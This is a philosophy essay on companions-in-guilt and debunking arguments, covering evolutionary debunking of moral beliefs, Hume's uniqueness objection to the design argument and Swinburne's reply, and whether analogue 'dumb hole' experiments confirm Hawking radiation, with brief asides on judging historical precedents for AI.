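Koon (2021) defends evolutionary debunking arguments against moral realism, arguing that they are fairly secure if we accept calibrationism. This is roughly the view that our confidence in a judgment should match how reliable we have reason to think we are on such matters. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, a reply to Street's critics, says that one of the most compelling objections to her argument is that it leads to global skepticism. The obvious reply is to restrict the doubt to moral beliefs.

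### Beliefs that are useful because they are true

Street's paper suggests such a restriction. True beliefs about a fire or an approaching predator are clearly useful, since the fire can burn you and the predator can eat you. Many other truths would have been useless to our ancestors. Most organisms gain nothing by detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, for example. Street thinks that independent moral truths are also like this, because we cannot physically encounter them. John Wilkins similarly says in *Travel diary 11 Notre Dame* that the argument works for religion and morality but fails where evolution "tracks fitness by tracking truth".

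So a debunker could say that an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief only if the belief's truth plays no part in explaining why it was useful. We have a reason to accept this restriction apart from any wish to spare perception, because if we can explain a belief in the same way whether or not it is true, the fact that people hold it is little evidence about whether it is true. The restriction also fits the hypnotist, who could have planted the belief about Hayes whoever the twentieth president was.

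Perception seems to roughly satisfy the condition. Many false alarms about predators can survive selection, because fleeing from a shadow does less harm than ignoring a lion. But the alarms are useful only because some of them are true. We learned about lions and false alarms by observation, so this isn't independent proof that perception is reliable. Debunkers who rely on the restriction must therefore give up NO GOOD.

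The restriction less clearly protects induction. The belief that the next tiger will eat meat is useful because it is true. But people would have benefited from also believing that past tigers give us a *reason* to expect this, at least on Street's account, whether or not there were independent truths about reasons. Heathwood's proposal that it is reasonable to believe what is likely to be true may close this gap, because reasons for belief would then be facts about probability, which our ancestors clearly gained by tracking. A debunker who rejects his proposal relies on judgments about evidence that her own principle undermines. Arithmetic is another doubtful case, for the reasons that Clarke-Doane and De Cruz dispute.

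### Three thermometers

A woman rents a cottage with a thermometer on the wall that reads 21 degrees. As far as she knows, nobody has ever checked it. If she refused to trust any thermometer without an independent check, she would need a second thermometer to check this one and a third to check the second. But she has no reason to think the reading is wrong, so she can sensibly believe it.

In another cottage she puts the thermometer in a glass of melting ice, and it still reads 21. She knows independently of this thermometer that ice melts at zero, so she now has evidence that it is wrong. She should ignore it, but the test gives her no reason to doubt the thermometer in her car.

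Moral beliefs, as Street describes them, are more like a third thermometer whose needle is painted on as decoration. When the owner tells the woman this, she doesn't learn that the reading is wrong, but she should stop relying on it. This supports Koon and the debunkers, because a belief can lose its support without being shown to be false. It also casts doubt on Modal Security. If the needle is painted at 21 degrees and the room is always at 21 degrees, the reading could not easily have been wrong, but someone who doesn't know the temperature still shouldn't rely on it.

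The woman can tell that a painted needle will usually be wrong, Vavova objects, because she knows that rooms get warmer and colder and that paint doesn't respond. If she knew that the owner always kept the room at 21, learning that the needle was painted wouldn't trouble her. In the moral case, a debunker asks us to set aside everything we believe about morality, so we can't tell how far from the truth our moral beliefs are likely to be.

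This leaves the debunker with the principle that we should give up a belief when we learn that whatever produced it did not depend on its being true. The principle falls somewhere between Vavova's two and is more plausible than NO GOOD, since it does not discredit perception and it explains what is wrong with the painted needle. But along with moral beliefs, it may discredit arithmetic and our judgments about evidence, and the debunker needs judgments about evidence to argue for anything.

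### What a local doubt needs

Vavova's example of a doubt that does stay local comes from hiring. Studies have found that people reading otherwise identical CVs favor candidates with stereotypically white names. A manager who learns this has good reason to distrust her ranking of candidates, because she still believes a name has no bearing on how well someone will do the job. She doesn't need to know why people have this bias, and the discovery gives her no reason to doubt her eyesight or her other moral beliefs.

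Vavova generalizes this into her Inverse Rule of Debunking, under which the more ambitious a debunking argument is, the weaker it can be. The argument's strength depends on the kind of beliefs it leaves in place, not on how many. Knowing the whole phone book by heart, for example, wouldn't help anyone detect a moral mistake. She compares this to disagreement. If you disagree with Anne about abortion but agree with her about the rest of morality, her view should worry you. If you disagree with Clarisse about every moral question, her view of abortion should worry you much less, because you share no ground that either of you could use to show the other is wrong.

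Objections to AI precedents can fail in the same way. Someone who rejects the nuclear precedent because nobody has proved that history carries over to AI is asking for a proof that no inference from experience can supply. A better objection would be that inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, while software is easy to copy and hide. This is a reason to expect the precedent to mislead about verification, and the critic can offer it only because she trusts what people have learned about weapons and software.

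An evolutionary argument aimed at only some moral beliefs can still cast doubt on others. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use evolution to challenge one group of moral intuitions, such as the intuition that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people, even though most people would divert the trolley toward one person to save five. They suggest that we recoil from pushing because our ancestors experienced violence at close range but had no way to kill by pulling a lever. Vavova thinks the evolutionary explanation adds little to this argument, because anyone who sees no moral difference between pushing a man and pulling a lever already has a reason to suspect a mistake. If the argument relies on the evolutionary explanation alone, it also threatens the impartial concern for others that Greene and Singer want to keep, since that concern may have grown out of an evolved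 concern for family and friends.

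## Hume's objection that the universe is unique

People who reject a precedent usually object that the new case differs from the old one. David Hume considered a stronger objection, that the new case has no parallel at all. It applies to the design argument for God, according to which the universe has the kind of order found in things people make, such as houses, so it probably had something like a builder too. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, after his death, a character called Philo objects that there are many houses but only one universe, and that nobody can say what usually causes a universe because nobody has seen one begin.

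### The footprint and the half-finished building

Hume had already tried out the objection in *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State*, the eleventh section of his first *Enquiry* (1748). The section is a conversation in which the narrator's friend argues that we can infer nothing about God from the order of nature beyond what we already see in the world. The narrator asks why we shouldn't reason about the world as we would about a half-finished building surrounded by bricks, mortar and tools. Anyone who saw the building would infer that somebody had planned it and would soon finish it. Similarly, someone who sees a single human footprint on a beach infers that there was a second one, which the sea has washed away. The narrator asks how his friend can accept these inferences and reject the one about God.

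The friend answers that we know about people from many other sources. By itself, the footprint shows only that something of that shape pressed into the sand. We infer a second foot because we already know that people have two. But we know God only through the world, and he belongs to no species whose other members we have met.

The narrator then adds a doubt of his own. He thinks we can infer one kind of thing from another only when we have found the two constantly together. If an effect were "entirely singular" and fell under no known species, he doesn't see how anyone could conjecture about its cause. He drops the subject because he thinks it would lead to overly delicate reasoning.

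### Philo and the other earths

In Hume's *Dialogues*, Philo's first and milder objection is that evidence weakens as cases become less alike. Having found that blood circulates in some people, we don't doubt that it circulates in the next person. Finding it in frogs and fishes gives only a strong presumption that it circulates in people too. And those who concluded from the circulation of blood that sap circulates in plants were wrong. Philo thinks the universe is so unlike a house that the design argument can offer at most a guess.

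This still leaves the argument a little weight, which the uniqueness objection removes. Philo doubts that experience can teach us anything about objects that are "single, individual, without parallel, or specific resemblance". He says we would need experience of the origin of worlds to infer that an orderly universe comes from a mind.

Cleanthes, who defends the design argument, replies with a companion in guilt. He says a quibbler could raise the same objection to Copernicus by asking whether he had seen any other earths move. Philo interrupts to say that we do have other earths. The moon and Venus turn on their axes, the planets go round the sun, and Jupiter and Saturn have moons of their own. He adds that astronomers had to justify this comparison, because philosophers had taught that the heavenly bodies consisted of a special, unchanging substance. Galileo began by arguing that the moon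 resembles the earth in its shape, density, uneven surface, and darkness where the sun does not light it. Only then could astronomers apply what they knew about one body to another. Philo asks whether Cleanthes can show any such similarity between building a house and the beginning of a universe.

Cleanthes thinks the similarity between nature and human art is too obvious to need proof. He asks Philo to imagine a voice from the clouds that speaks to every nation at once in its own language and gives wise instruction. Cleanthes says Philo would surely attribute it to a mind, although it would be far louder than any human voice and nobody had ever heard one like it. Philo looks embarrassed, and the third speaker, Demea, steps in before he can answer. Philo could have replied that everybody has learned from experience that speech comes from minds, and that we have no reason to think a louder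 voice is less likely to come from one.

### Swinburne's reply

Swinburne (1968), in *The Argument from Design*, finds two objections in Philo's remarks about experience. One is that we can't infer an unobserved cause unless we have observed other causes of the same kind. Swinburne answers with an example from physics. Moving billiard balls exert pressure on the walls of a container, and gases exert a similar pressure. Without observing any gas particles, scientists concluded that gases consist of moving particles like billiard balls but much smaller. In general, if Bs cause As, and some new things resemble As, we can infer that something resembling Bs causes the new things, provided that we have no better explanation.

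Such an inference is stronger when the cases are more alike. Nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travels through an elastic solid, the aether, much as other waves travel through ordinary solids. But light behaved so differently from those waves that the aether would have needed very peculiar properties, and physicists decided the argument for it was weak.

The other objection is that we can't draw conclusions about the only object of its kind. Swinburne replies that cosmologists reach well-tested conclusions about the universe as a whole, as anthropologists do about the origins of the human race, which is also the only one we know of. Cleary's Viewpoint (2023), a blog, quotes a fuller version of his reply that mentions the universe's size, age, density and rate of expansion. This is a companions-in-guilt argument against Philo, because if we can't learn about something unique,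 cosmology is impossible too.

### Unique under which description?

Swinburne argues that "uniqueness is relative to description". Everything we can describe is unique under some descriptions but not others. A house is one of millions, but it is the only house at its address. Similarly, the universe is the only thing that contains all the others, but it is also a number of material bodies in empty space, as the solar system is.

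So we can't evaluate Philo's objection until we know which descriptions he has in mind. If the universe only has to be unique under some description, the objection also rules out inferences about houses. If it has to be unique under every description, the objection rules out nothing, because no object meets that condition. The narrator of the *Enquiry* comes close to this second reading when he imagines an effect that resembles nothing we know, though he is careful to attribute the assumption that the universe is such an effect to his friend's opponents. The objection is useful only if it claims that the universe is unique under the descriptions relevant to what caused it.

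However, anything can be put in some class as easily as it can be called unique. The universe and the solar system are both collections of bodies, but that doesn't tell us whether anybody designed either of them. Likewise, an AI system more capable than people in every respect would be the first of its kind, but it would also be a computer program and, in all likelihood, a commercial product. We can still infer that it will have bugs, because it is a program. But the fact that it is a product doesn't by itself show that it will spread as slowly as electricity did.

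The design argument's analogy is meant to place the universe in the class of machines, and we know a great deal about where machines come from. If the universe belongs in that class, it is not unique in the way the objection requires. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), a blog that works through J. C. A. Gaskin's book on Hume and religion, Gaskin concedes this at the end of his discussion of the uniqueness objection. Hume can still answer that the analogy is too weak to place the universe among machines, but that repeats Philo's milder point.

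Swinburne reaches nearly the same conclusion. He says that the design argument depends entirely on how strong the analogy is, and he declines to assess it, suggesting that the task suits preachers and poets better than philosophers. His reply removes the objection from uniqueness but leaves open whether the design argument is any good.

### What cosmologists have

Followers of Hume can also deny parity, as Philo did with Copernicus, and Philosophical Disquisitions gives their answer. An archaeologist who digs up an unfamiliar object can infer that a person made it because she knows how people work and what they like to make. Cosmologists use what they know about how matter behaves today to work out how it behaved long ago, and they can compare their theories with experiments that try to recreate conditions in the early universe. Both use what they know about the world to explain something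 else within it, but nobody has comparable knowledge about causes outside the universe.

This is a good answer, but it doesn't fit everything Philo says. He also argues that we can't draw conclusions about the whole from a part. Watching a hair grow teaches us nothing about how a man comes into being, he says, and we have seen only a small part of the universe for a short time. If seeing only a part were enough to block an inference, it would block cosmology too. Cosmologists can reply that they have checked whether local regularities hold elsewhere. For example, the light of distant stars contains the spectral lines that chemical elements produce in the laboratory. The Humean therefore has to drop Philo's ban and instead require evidence that a regularity extends beyond the observed cases.

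The later literature contains rather little argument on this exact point. *The Design Argument*, a paper on Hume's critique, describes the dispute that followed between Swinburne and a critic named Olding. The dispute was mostly about other things, such as whether a person moving his own body is a good model for an agent who has no body. *Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis*, a thesis on arguments for God, sides with Gaskin and calls his criticism of Swinburne cogent. Casurella, in *Hume's Scepticism vs. Swinburne's Inference*, also sides with Hume. He quotes Robert Hurlbutt, who wrote in 1965 that we can show what causes something only if we have observed the cause and effect together, and that nobody has seen even one world begin. This requirement is too strict, because it would also prevent us from showing what caused the human race, which nobody saw begin.

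Temple (1992), in *Hume's Logical Objection to the Argument From Design*, points out that the objection applies to every theory of the origin of the universe, including purely materialist ones. Hume apparently accepted this and regarded all such theories as conjectures. Someone who rejects a designer because the universe is unique therefore can't claim that experience favors a materialist account. To argue for materialism, they need grounds other than experience, or they have to give up the uniqueness objection.

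### Simplicity instead of a test

Swinburne later defended belief in God with probabilities, in a book called *The Existence of God*. He uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how probable a hypothesis *h* is, given evidence *e* and background knowledge *k*:

P(*h* | *e*, *k*) = P(*e* | *h*, *k*) × P(*h* | *k*) / P(*e* | *k*)

*Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis* illustrates it with a murder. The police find Smith's fingerprints on the weapon that killed Jones. This makes Smith's guilt more probable, provided the fingerprints were likely to be there if he was guilty and unlikely to be there if he wasn't. How probable his guilt was beforehand also matters, and that depends on facts such as whether he had threatened Jones or had a good alibi. The police can estimate all this because they know a lot about weapons, fingerprints and people.

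In Swinburne's argument from the existence of the universe, *e* is the whole physical universe. That leaves no facts about the world to serve as background knowledge, so *k* contains only logical truths. This is the Humean's complaint in another form, since nothing in *k* could connect universes with their causes. Swinburne relies on simplicity instead. He thinks a God of unlimited power is a much simpler starting point than a complicated universe that exists for no reason, and therefore more probable before we look at any evidence.

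Philosophers of religion disagree about whether this is possible. Alvin Plantinga denies that hypotheses have probabilities independently of all experience. John Hick thinks that belief in God and naturalism are so comprehensive that there is no neutral way to weigh them against each other. Scientists also prefer simple hypotheses, but they usually choose among candidates that experience has already narrowed down. If Plantinga or Hick is right, simplicity can't make up for a missing connection, and Bayes' theorem doesn't help because there are no probabilities to put into it.

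### Testing before or after

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Gaskin holds that we may explain a thing by something very different only if we can examine that other thing independently. Biologists can explain life by chemistry because they can study the chemicals under a microscope. But this demand is too strict, because it would have ruled out explaining the pressure of gases by particles that physicists couldn't observe. Physicists were entitled to propose the particles because they could test the proposal afterwards, for example by checking how the pressure changed when they compressed the gas.

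The design hypothesis also does badly by this standard. Hume has the friend in the *Enquiry* say that "no new fact can ever be inferred from the religious hypothesis". Swinburne might point out that the laws of nature go on holding every year, which he argues makes it less and less plausible that the order of the universe is an accident. But people who take the laws to be basic, with no designer behind them, also expect them to go on holding.

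The design argument has also misled people. Cleanthes thought that anyone who examined an eye would see at once that somebody had designed it. Swinburne accepts that Darwin explained this kind of order by natural processes and that this devastated eighteenth-century design arguments, so he bases his own version on the laws of nature. Eyes do resemble machines, but nobody had tested whether the resemblance extended to their causes.

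Philo could have used a principled restriction on arguments from precedent. A precedent supports a conclusion only weakly, and perhaps not at all, if nobody has or can get evidence that the features it shares with the new case matter to that conclusion. This restriction also explains what went wrong with the inference from blood to sap, so it isn't designed just to exclude God. Cosmology and the study of human origins both satisfy it. It does not solve Hume's general problem of induction, because every test relies on induction.

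An untested analogy is less of a problem when people can still test it. The analogy with blood gave botanists a reason to investigate sap, and experiments then settled the question. Precedents for AI often imply predictions about the next few years, which people can also check. Neither Philo nor Swinburne describes an observation that would test an analogy about the origin of the universe.

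## Laboratory models of black holes

A black hole is a region of space where gravity is too strong for light to escape. In the mid-1970s Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes nevertheless give off radiation, but it would be too faint to detect. Physicists have therefore built laboratory systems that trap sound much as a black hole traps light, and some report that these systems radiate in the way Hawking's calculation suggests. Philosophers disagree about whether these results are evidence about real black holes. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2019), argue that the inference assumes what it sets out to prove. Evans and Thébault, in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2020), reply that this objection can either be answered or leads to skepticism about all learning from experience.

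### Hawking's prediction

Physicists often explain Hawking radiation with a rough picture in which pairs of particles constantly appear in empty space and recombine. If a pair appears at the edge of a black hole, called its event horizon, one partner may fall in while the other escapes. Hawking's actual calculation uses quantum field theory in curved spacetime, which describes matter with quantum theory and gravity with Einstein's general relativity, and ignores the radiation's effect on the black hole's gravity. He found that a region with no particles before the black hole forms will later contain the radiation of a warm body.

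Heavier black holes are colder. According to Crowther and colleagues, the black holes that astronomers can detect are several million times colder than the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space. Very light black holes would be hotter, but nobody has found one or knows how to make one. *On the nature of the black hole information problem* (2025) concludes that experimental confirmation may be out of reach for the foreseeable future.

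Most physicists believe in the radiation anyway, partly because it explains an older analogy. In the early 1970s Jacob Bekenstein noticed that the area of a black hole's horizon behaves like entropy in the theory of heat. People doubted that the analogy had any physical meaning, since an object that absorbs everything and emits nothing must have a temperature of zero. Hawking removed this objection when he calculated that black holes radiate and so have a temperature.

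Hawking's calculation has a known weakness, called the trans-Planckian problem. Light stretches as it climbs away from a horizon, so the radiation that reaches a distant observer must have started with a much shorter wavelength. If we trace it back far enough, the wavelength falls below the Planck length, where physicists expect Hawking's framework to fail. Nobody has the theory of quantum gravity that would describe what happens at that scale.

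### Waterfalls and condensates

In 1972 William Unruh imagined a fish screaming as it goes over a waterfall. The water speeds up as it nears the drop, and beyond the point where it flows faster than sound, no scream can travel upstream. According to *Hawking for everyone* (2024), Unruh showed almost a decade later that the same equations describe this sonic horizon and the horizon of a black hole. Physicists call such systems dumb holes because no sound comes out of them.

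Unruh could then repeat Hawking's derivation for sound. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, give the temperature it predicts, in units that set the constants of nature to one:

T = (1/2π) × dv/dr, at the point where v = c

Here v is the speed of the fluid, r is position and c is the speed of sound. The more sharply the flow speeds up at the horizon, the warmer the radiation.

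The analogy extends to the weakness in Hawking's calculation. If we trace the sound back to the horizon, its wavelength becomes shorter than the distance between atoms, and the equations for a smooth fluid no longer apply. But physicists know how fluids behave at that scale, so they can find out whether the radiation would still occur. Unruh's numerical calculations in 1995 indicated that it would.

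In 2011 Silke Weinfurtner and colleagues found a version of the effect in surface waves on water. They had to stimulate it by sending in waves, whereas a black hole would radiate spontaneously. Jeff Steinhauer looked for the spontaneous effect at the Technion in Israel, using a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum system. *Ultra-cold atoms as quantum simulators for relativistic phenomena* (2025) describes the method. A laser beam created a step that moved through the condensate, and the atoms flowed over it like water over a fall. Hawking's reasoning implies that the horizon should produce pairs of entangled sound particles, one escaping and one falling in. The experimenters measured the density of the gas over many runs and looked for correlations between the two sides of the horizon. Nobody could make this comparison with a real black hole, because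 no signal comes out from the inside.

Steinhauer reported entangled radiation in 2016, and in 2019 he and his colleagues reported that the radiation was thermal and gave its temperature. The evidence for entanglement relies on additional assumptions, although *Ultra-cold atoms as quantum simulators for relativistic phenomena* says there is a good chance that the experiment detected Hawking radiation. *A Brief Review of Quantum Tunneling* (2025) mentions that another mechanism, the Bogoliubov-Cherenkov-Landau effect, could have influenced the observations. Philosophers mostly set these doubts aside and argue about what would follow if the experiments had worked perfectly.

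### Why sound might be evidence about black holes

In 2017 Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued that such experiments could confirm that black holes radiate. They relied on universality. Physicists call a phenomenon universal if it doesn't depend on the details of the material and so occurs in very different systems. For example, metals and fluids can go through phase transitions in mathematically the same way.

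Unruh and Ralf Schützhold argued in 2005 that Hawking radiation is universal if four conditions hold. The usual description of how waves travel must fail only near the horizon. There must be a preferred frame of reference that falls freely into the hole. The shortest waves must start in their lowest energy state. And the waves' surroundings must change much more slowly than the waves vibrate. Dardashti and his coauthors thought that finding the effect in several different media would support the claim that it doesn't depend on the details of the underlying physics, and so the claim that black holes radiate too.

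The theoretical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Nappo and Cangiotti point out that it only shows what happens if the conditions hold. Unruh and Schützhold found counterexamples that "do not appear to be unphysical or artificial", and they left open whether black holes meet the conditions. Crowther and colleagues add that a preferred frame would violate Lorentz invariance, a symmetry of relativity, and that experiments have made such a violation unlikely. According to Field's *Putting theory in its place* (2021), a paper by Thébault, Sean Gryb and Patricia Palacios also found these arguments broadly unconvincing compared with the established universality arguments in other areas of physics.

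### The charge of circularity

Crowther and colleagues distinguish two claims. One is that anything our current theory of black holes describes accurately will radiate. The other is that actual black holes radiate. They think laboratory experiments can confirm only the first. To reach the second, we have to assume that the theory is accurate for black holes, and physicists wanted to detect Hawking radiation partly to find out whether it is.

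Crowther and colleagues compare this case to that of a pendulum and an electrical circuit, which resonate in the same way because the same equation describes both. Physicists can study both systems and check that the equation applies to each. They can run similar checks on a dumb hole, but they can't check whether Hawking's framework applies to a black hole. Crowther and colleagues conclude that the experiments give no confirmation at all, though they may still help physicists explore the theory.

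Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg later produced a version with Stephan Hartmann that uses probabilities. It assumes only that there is some chance the theory is accurate for black holes, and that universality would make this more likely. Crowther and colleagues still think this assumes too much. They find it suspicious that laboratory work could make us ever more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole".

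### Evans and Thébault's reply

Evans and Thébault first ask what kind of circularity this is. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. No inductive argument can be premise-circular, because its conclusion goes beyond what its premises guarantee. Crowther and colleagues might mean instead that the argument gives the conclusion some chance of being true before the evidence comes in. But every inductive argument has to do that, because by Bayes' theorem a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. For example, someone who has seen a white raven is certain that not all ravens are black, and no number of black ravens will change her mind. If an inference is faulty whenever its conclusion started with some probability, nobody can learn anything from experience.

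Evans and Thébault think rule circularity is a more promising reading. An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. To explain why this isn't always a fault, they separate several assumptions that people make when they reason from experience:

- the future will resemble the past;
- distant things resemble nearby things;
- things of one type, such as electrons, resemble each other;
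- things of different types share certain behavior.

Someone can accept some of these assumptions and doubt others. Suppose a man trusts inferences from past to future but not from nearby to distant places. We can tell him that distant places have regularly turned out to resemble nearby ones, so he should expect this to continue. This argument uses only a kind of inference he already accepts. Evans and Thébault call this inductive triangulation, which means supporting one kind of inductive reasoning with another, independent kind. It won't persuade someone who rejects all induction, because each assumption we appeal to would need support in turn, but Crowther and colleagues don't reject all induction.

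Evans and Thébault imagine arguing with a "selective sceptic" who doubts only inferences between systems of different types. We could find an effect in one medium, predict it in another, and test the prediction. If such predictions kept succeeding, this skeptic would have a reason to trust the next one. If the doubt is instead about systems that nobody can access, we can point to the many cases where scientists have learned about such systems.

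They use this to define reasonable doubt. A doubt about an inductive inference is reasonable if further inductive reasoning could reduce it, and unreasonable otherwise. This correctly classes the doubts of people who reject all induction as unreasonable, but it does the same to some sensible doubts. Suppose a historian infers from the letters of Roman husbands what Caesar said to his wife on his last morning. We can sensibly doubt this even if no further evidence will ever turn up. The doubt is hard to reduce because the evidence is missing, and it doesn't commit us to doubting anything else. A doubt about black holes might be like this.

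### Fusion in the Sun

Evans and Thébault defend inferences about inaccessible systems by using the theory of how stars produce energy as a companion. The Sun shines because nuclear reactions in its core turn hydrogen into helium. A photon produced there travels only about a centimeter before it interacts with matter, so the light we see comes from the Sun's outer layers. Nobody can experiment on the core either, but physicists worked out which reactions take place there.

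They started with two constraints. First, any proposed reaction had to leave behind the elements found in stars and the space between them, which astronomers identify by comparing spectra with those of samples on Earth. Some early proposals failed because they implied the wrong amounts of lithium, beryllium or helium. Second, the reactions had to run at a speed that fits how long stars live. Astronomers estimate lifetimes from clusters of stars that formed together, and physicists measure reaction rates in particle accelerators. Reactions in which light elements capture protons were generally too fast, and those with heavy elements were too slow.

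Two processes satisfied both constraints. In the proton-proton chain, hydrogen turns into helium by way of deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. In the carbon-nitrogen-oxygen cycle, a carbon nucleus captures four protons one after another, releases a helium nucleus and becomes carbon again. Laboratory measurements show that the cycle works best at temperatures higher than the Sun's, so the chain produces most of the Sun's energy. Evans and Thébault say the theory was "well supported" at this stage, meaning that scientists could treat its predictions as likely to be true.

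The reactions also produce neutrinos, particles that interact so weakly with matter that most escape straight from the core. This gave physicists a more direct test, but when Raymond Davis and colleagues published the first results in 1968, they had detected fewer neutrinos than the theory predicted. Neutrinos turned out to come in three kinds, called flavors, and to change from one to another, so the early detector had missed some of them. Physicists later built detectors sensitive to the other flavors, including one at Sudbury in Canada that reported results in 2001. After they corrected the prediction using these results and experiments with neutrinos on Earth, theory and observation agreed. Evans and Thébault count the theory as "established" from this point, meaning that scientists can treat its predictions as true.

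This is a good reply to anyone who says we can't learn about a system we can neither manipulate nor see. Crowther and colleagues come close to saying so when they call inaccessibility the key difference between analogue experiments and ordinary ones. But the Sun is a less suitable companion if their complaint is that nobody has shown that dumb holes and black holes are the same kind of system. Even before anyone detected neutrinos, astronomers could observe consequences of what happens in stellar cores, such as the brightness and lifespan of stars. Nobody has observed any consequences of Hawking radiation. Physicists also had good evidence that hydrogen on Earth and hydrogen in the Sun are the same substance.

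Evans and Thébault accept that analogue experiments can't establish Hawking radiation by themselves, but they think black holes differ from the solar case only in degree. They note that black holes are partly accessible. For example, astronomers have inferred from the orbits of stars near the center of the Milky Way that there is a very heavy black hole there. General relativity, which implies that black holes have horizons, is also extremely well confirmed, and this supports the gravitational half of Hawking's framework. The disputed half is how quantum fields behave near a horizon, and we can't learn much about that from the orbits of stars.

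### When two systems are of the same type

At the 2022 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, a speaker from the University of Geneva answered Evans and Thébault in a talk called *Beyond the limits of analogue experiments*. The speaker argued that the question about black holes is relevantly different from Hume's problem of induction. When we reason from a laboratory system to an inaccessible one, we assume that the two are of the same type, and this substantial assumption needs independent support.

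This seems right. Hume's problem doesn't depend on any difference between the cases, but the doubt about dumb holes arises because nobody knows whether the sound's behavior depends on something black holes share. Evans and Thébault could reply that scientists often reclassify things, so an inference from one type to another may later look like an inference within a single type. But scientists usually reclassify things because they have found evidence that the things belong together.

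Grace Field has tried to specify what would count as independent support. According to Yetman's *Annotated bibliography* (2023), Field argued in a 2021 paper that universality arguments can't fill the gap unless we either know that the microscopic physics of the two systems is relevantly similar or can observe the large-scale behavior of both. These conditions are strict. If we could observe black holes radiating, we would hardly need the dumb holes. Cowie similarly objects that a companion becomes redundant when there is direct evidence. In her doctoral thesis, *Building Black Holes* (2023), Field defends a weaker requirement, arguing that analogue experiments can provide significant confirmation if we add a claim that is plausible on independent grounds and that matters significantly to both systems.

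Triangulation could also be useful for judging historical precedents for AI. A researcher could collect past predictions that people made about one technology by comparing it to another, and count how many came true. If the record were good, the researcher could answer someone who rejects all comparisons between technologies, but would need more evidence to support the nuclear precedent in particular.

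### Galileo's mountains

Nappo and Cangiotti think that dumb holes provide some evidence about black holes, but not much. They use Galileo's argument about the moon as a companion in guilt. In 1610 he saw through his telescope that the line between the moon's dark and bright parts was wavy. On Earth, the line between light and shadow is also wavy at sunrise, because light reaches the mountaintops before the valleys, so he concluded that the moon has mountains. He assumed, without independent proof, that light and shadow work the same way on the moon. By the standard of Crowther and colleagues, he begged the question, yet his observation was clearly evidence for mountains.

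Nappo and Cangiotti acknowledge a difference between the two cases. Galileo inferred similar causes from similar effects, while physicists who study dumb holes infer similar effects from similar causes, the horizons. Nappo and Cangiotti compare this to testing a drug on mice to predict what it will do to people, but researchers have been able to check many such predictions in people. The example of Galileo shows that an inference can provide evidence even if it relies on an unproved assumption of similarity, but it doesn't show that the assumption is plausible for black holes.

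Nappo and Cangiotti also set out when evidence from one system supports a claim about another, adapting conditions that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1963. Let E be the observation that a dumb hole radiates, T the claim that black holes radiate, and X the claim that unknown physics at very short wavelengths doesn't significantly affect Hawking's prediction. None of the three may be certainly true or certainly false at the start. E then raises the probability of T if:

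1. T is more likely given X than it was before, or P(T | X) > P(T);
2. E is more likely if X is true than if it is false, or P(E | X) > P(E | not X);
3. once we know whether X is true, learning E doesn't make T less likely.

The third condition is needed because support doesn't always pass along a chain. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and tells us it is black. This doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If it is the ace of spades, it is certainly an ace. But the chance that it is an ace is still 1 in 13, the same as before. The chain fails the third condition because, if we knew that the card wasn't the ace of spades, learning that it was black would make an ace less likely. Evans and Thébault claim that if we may reason from accessible systems to inaccessible ones, and from one type of system to another, then we must be allowed to do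 both at once. This doesn't follow, since two steps that are each good may not make a good inference when combined.

The second condition is the most controversial for black holes. Nappo and Cangiotti quote Unruh, who grants that something could make gravity behave differently from every laboratory system but adds that "it is hard to imagine what that something could be". This isn't very reassuring, because nobody has a theory of quantum gravity, and the details of a theory we don't have are hard to imagine. They also cite Unruh's proof that in a certain kind of amplifier the quantum noise depends only on the amplifier's classical behavior. Horizons work like such amplifiers, so we can learn about quantum radiation from experiments with ordinary water waves. The proof supports inferring quantum effects from classical ones, but it doesn't rule out unexpected effects of gravity.

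### How far the doubt spreads

Crowther and colleagues explain their objection better with an example than with the charge of circularity. A functionalist thinks that anything organized in the right way is conscious, even the whole population of China if its members interacted like the parts of a brain. The functionalist gives this thesis a probability of 75 percent and a dualist gives it 1 percent, so neither rules it out. If they observe thousands of conscious humans, the dualist will rightly say that this is no evidence about whether China's population would be conscious.

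The observations are useless because both people already expected human beings to be conscious. In terms of Nappo and Cangiotti's second condition, E is equally likely whether or not X is true. The dualist can say this without doubting induction or giving any hypothesis a probability of zero.

The same could be true of dumb holes. Crowther and colleagues say that physicists already have well-tested theories of condensates. If those theories made sonic radiation almost certain whether or not black holes radiate, observing it told us almost nothing about black holes. Using probabilities, Dardashti and his coauthors similarly found that the more certain we are about the physics of the laboratory system, the less an experiment on it teaches us about the target. They concluded that experimenters should look for media whose physics is less certain. Nappo and Cangiotti object that you have to understand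 a medium well to recognize Hawking radiation in it. Both points can be right, since we can understand a medium well enough to know what to look for without being sure we will find it.

The critics' doubt is local if it concerns only the missing link between dumb holes and black holes. They can still trust inferences about the Sun, because physicists had independent evidence that the materials were the same. They can also accept Galileo's argument, because the wavy line would have been surprising without mountains. Their doubt extends to all induction only if they object to giving the hypothesis any initial probability, and Evans and Thébault are right to reject that version. But the local doubt doesn't support the conclusion that the experiments provide no confirmation. If the radiation could have failed to appear in some medium but appeared anyway, that is at least weak evidence that the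 details matter little.

Recent physics papers mostly support the experimenters. *Benasque Lectures on Gaussian Bosonic Systems and Analogue Gravity* (2025) calls the Hawking effect largely kinematic, meaning that it depends on how waves move near a horizon, not on the laws that produce the horizon. If this is true of real black holes, X becomes more plausible. A contributor to *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) argues that laboratory results have confirmed the universality of such effects, but leaves the full theory of quantum gravity for later work.

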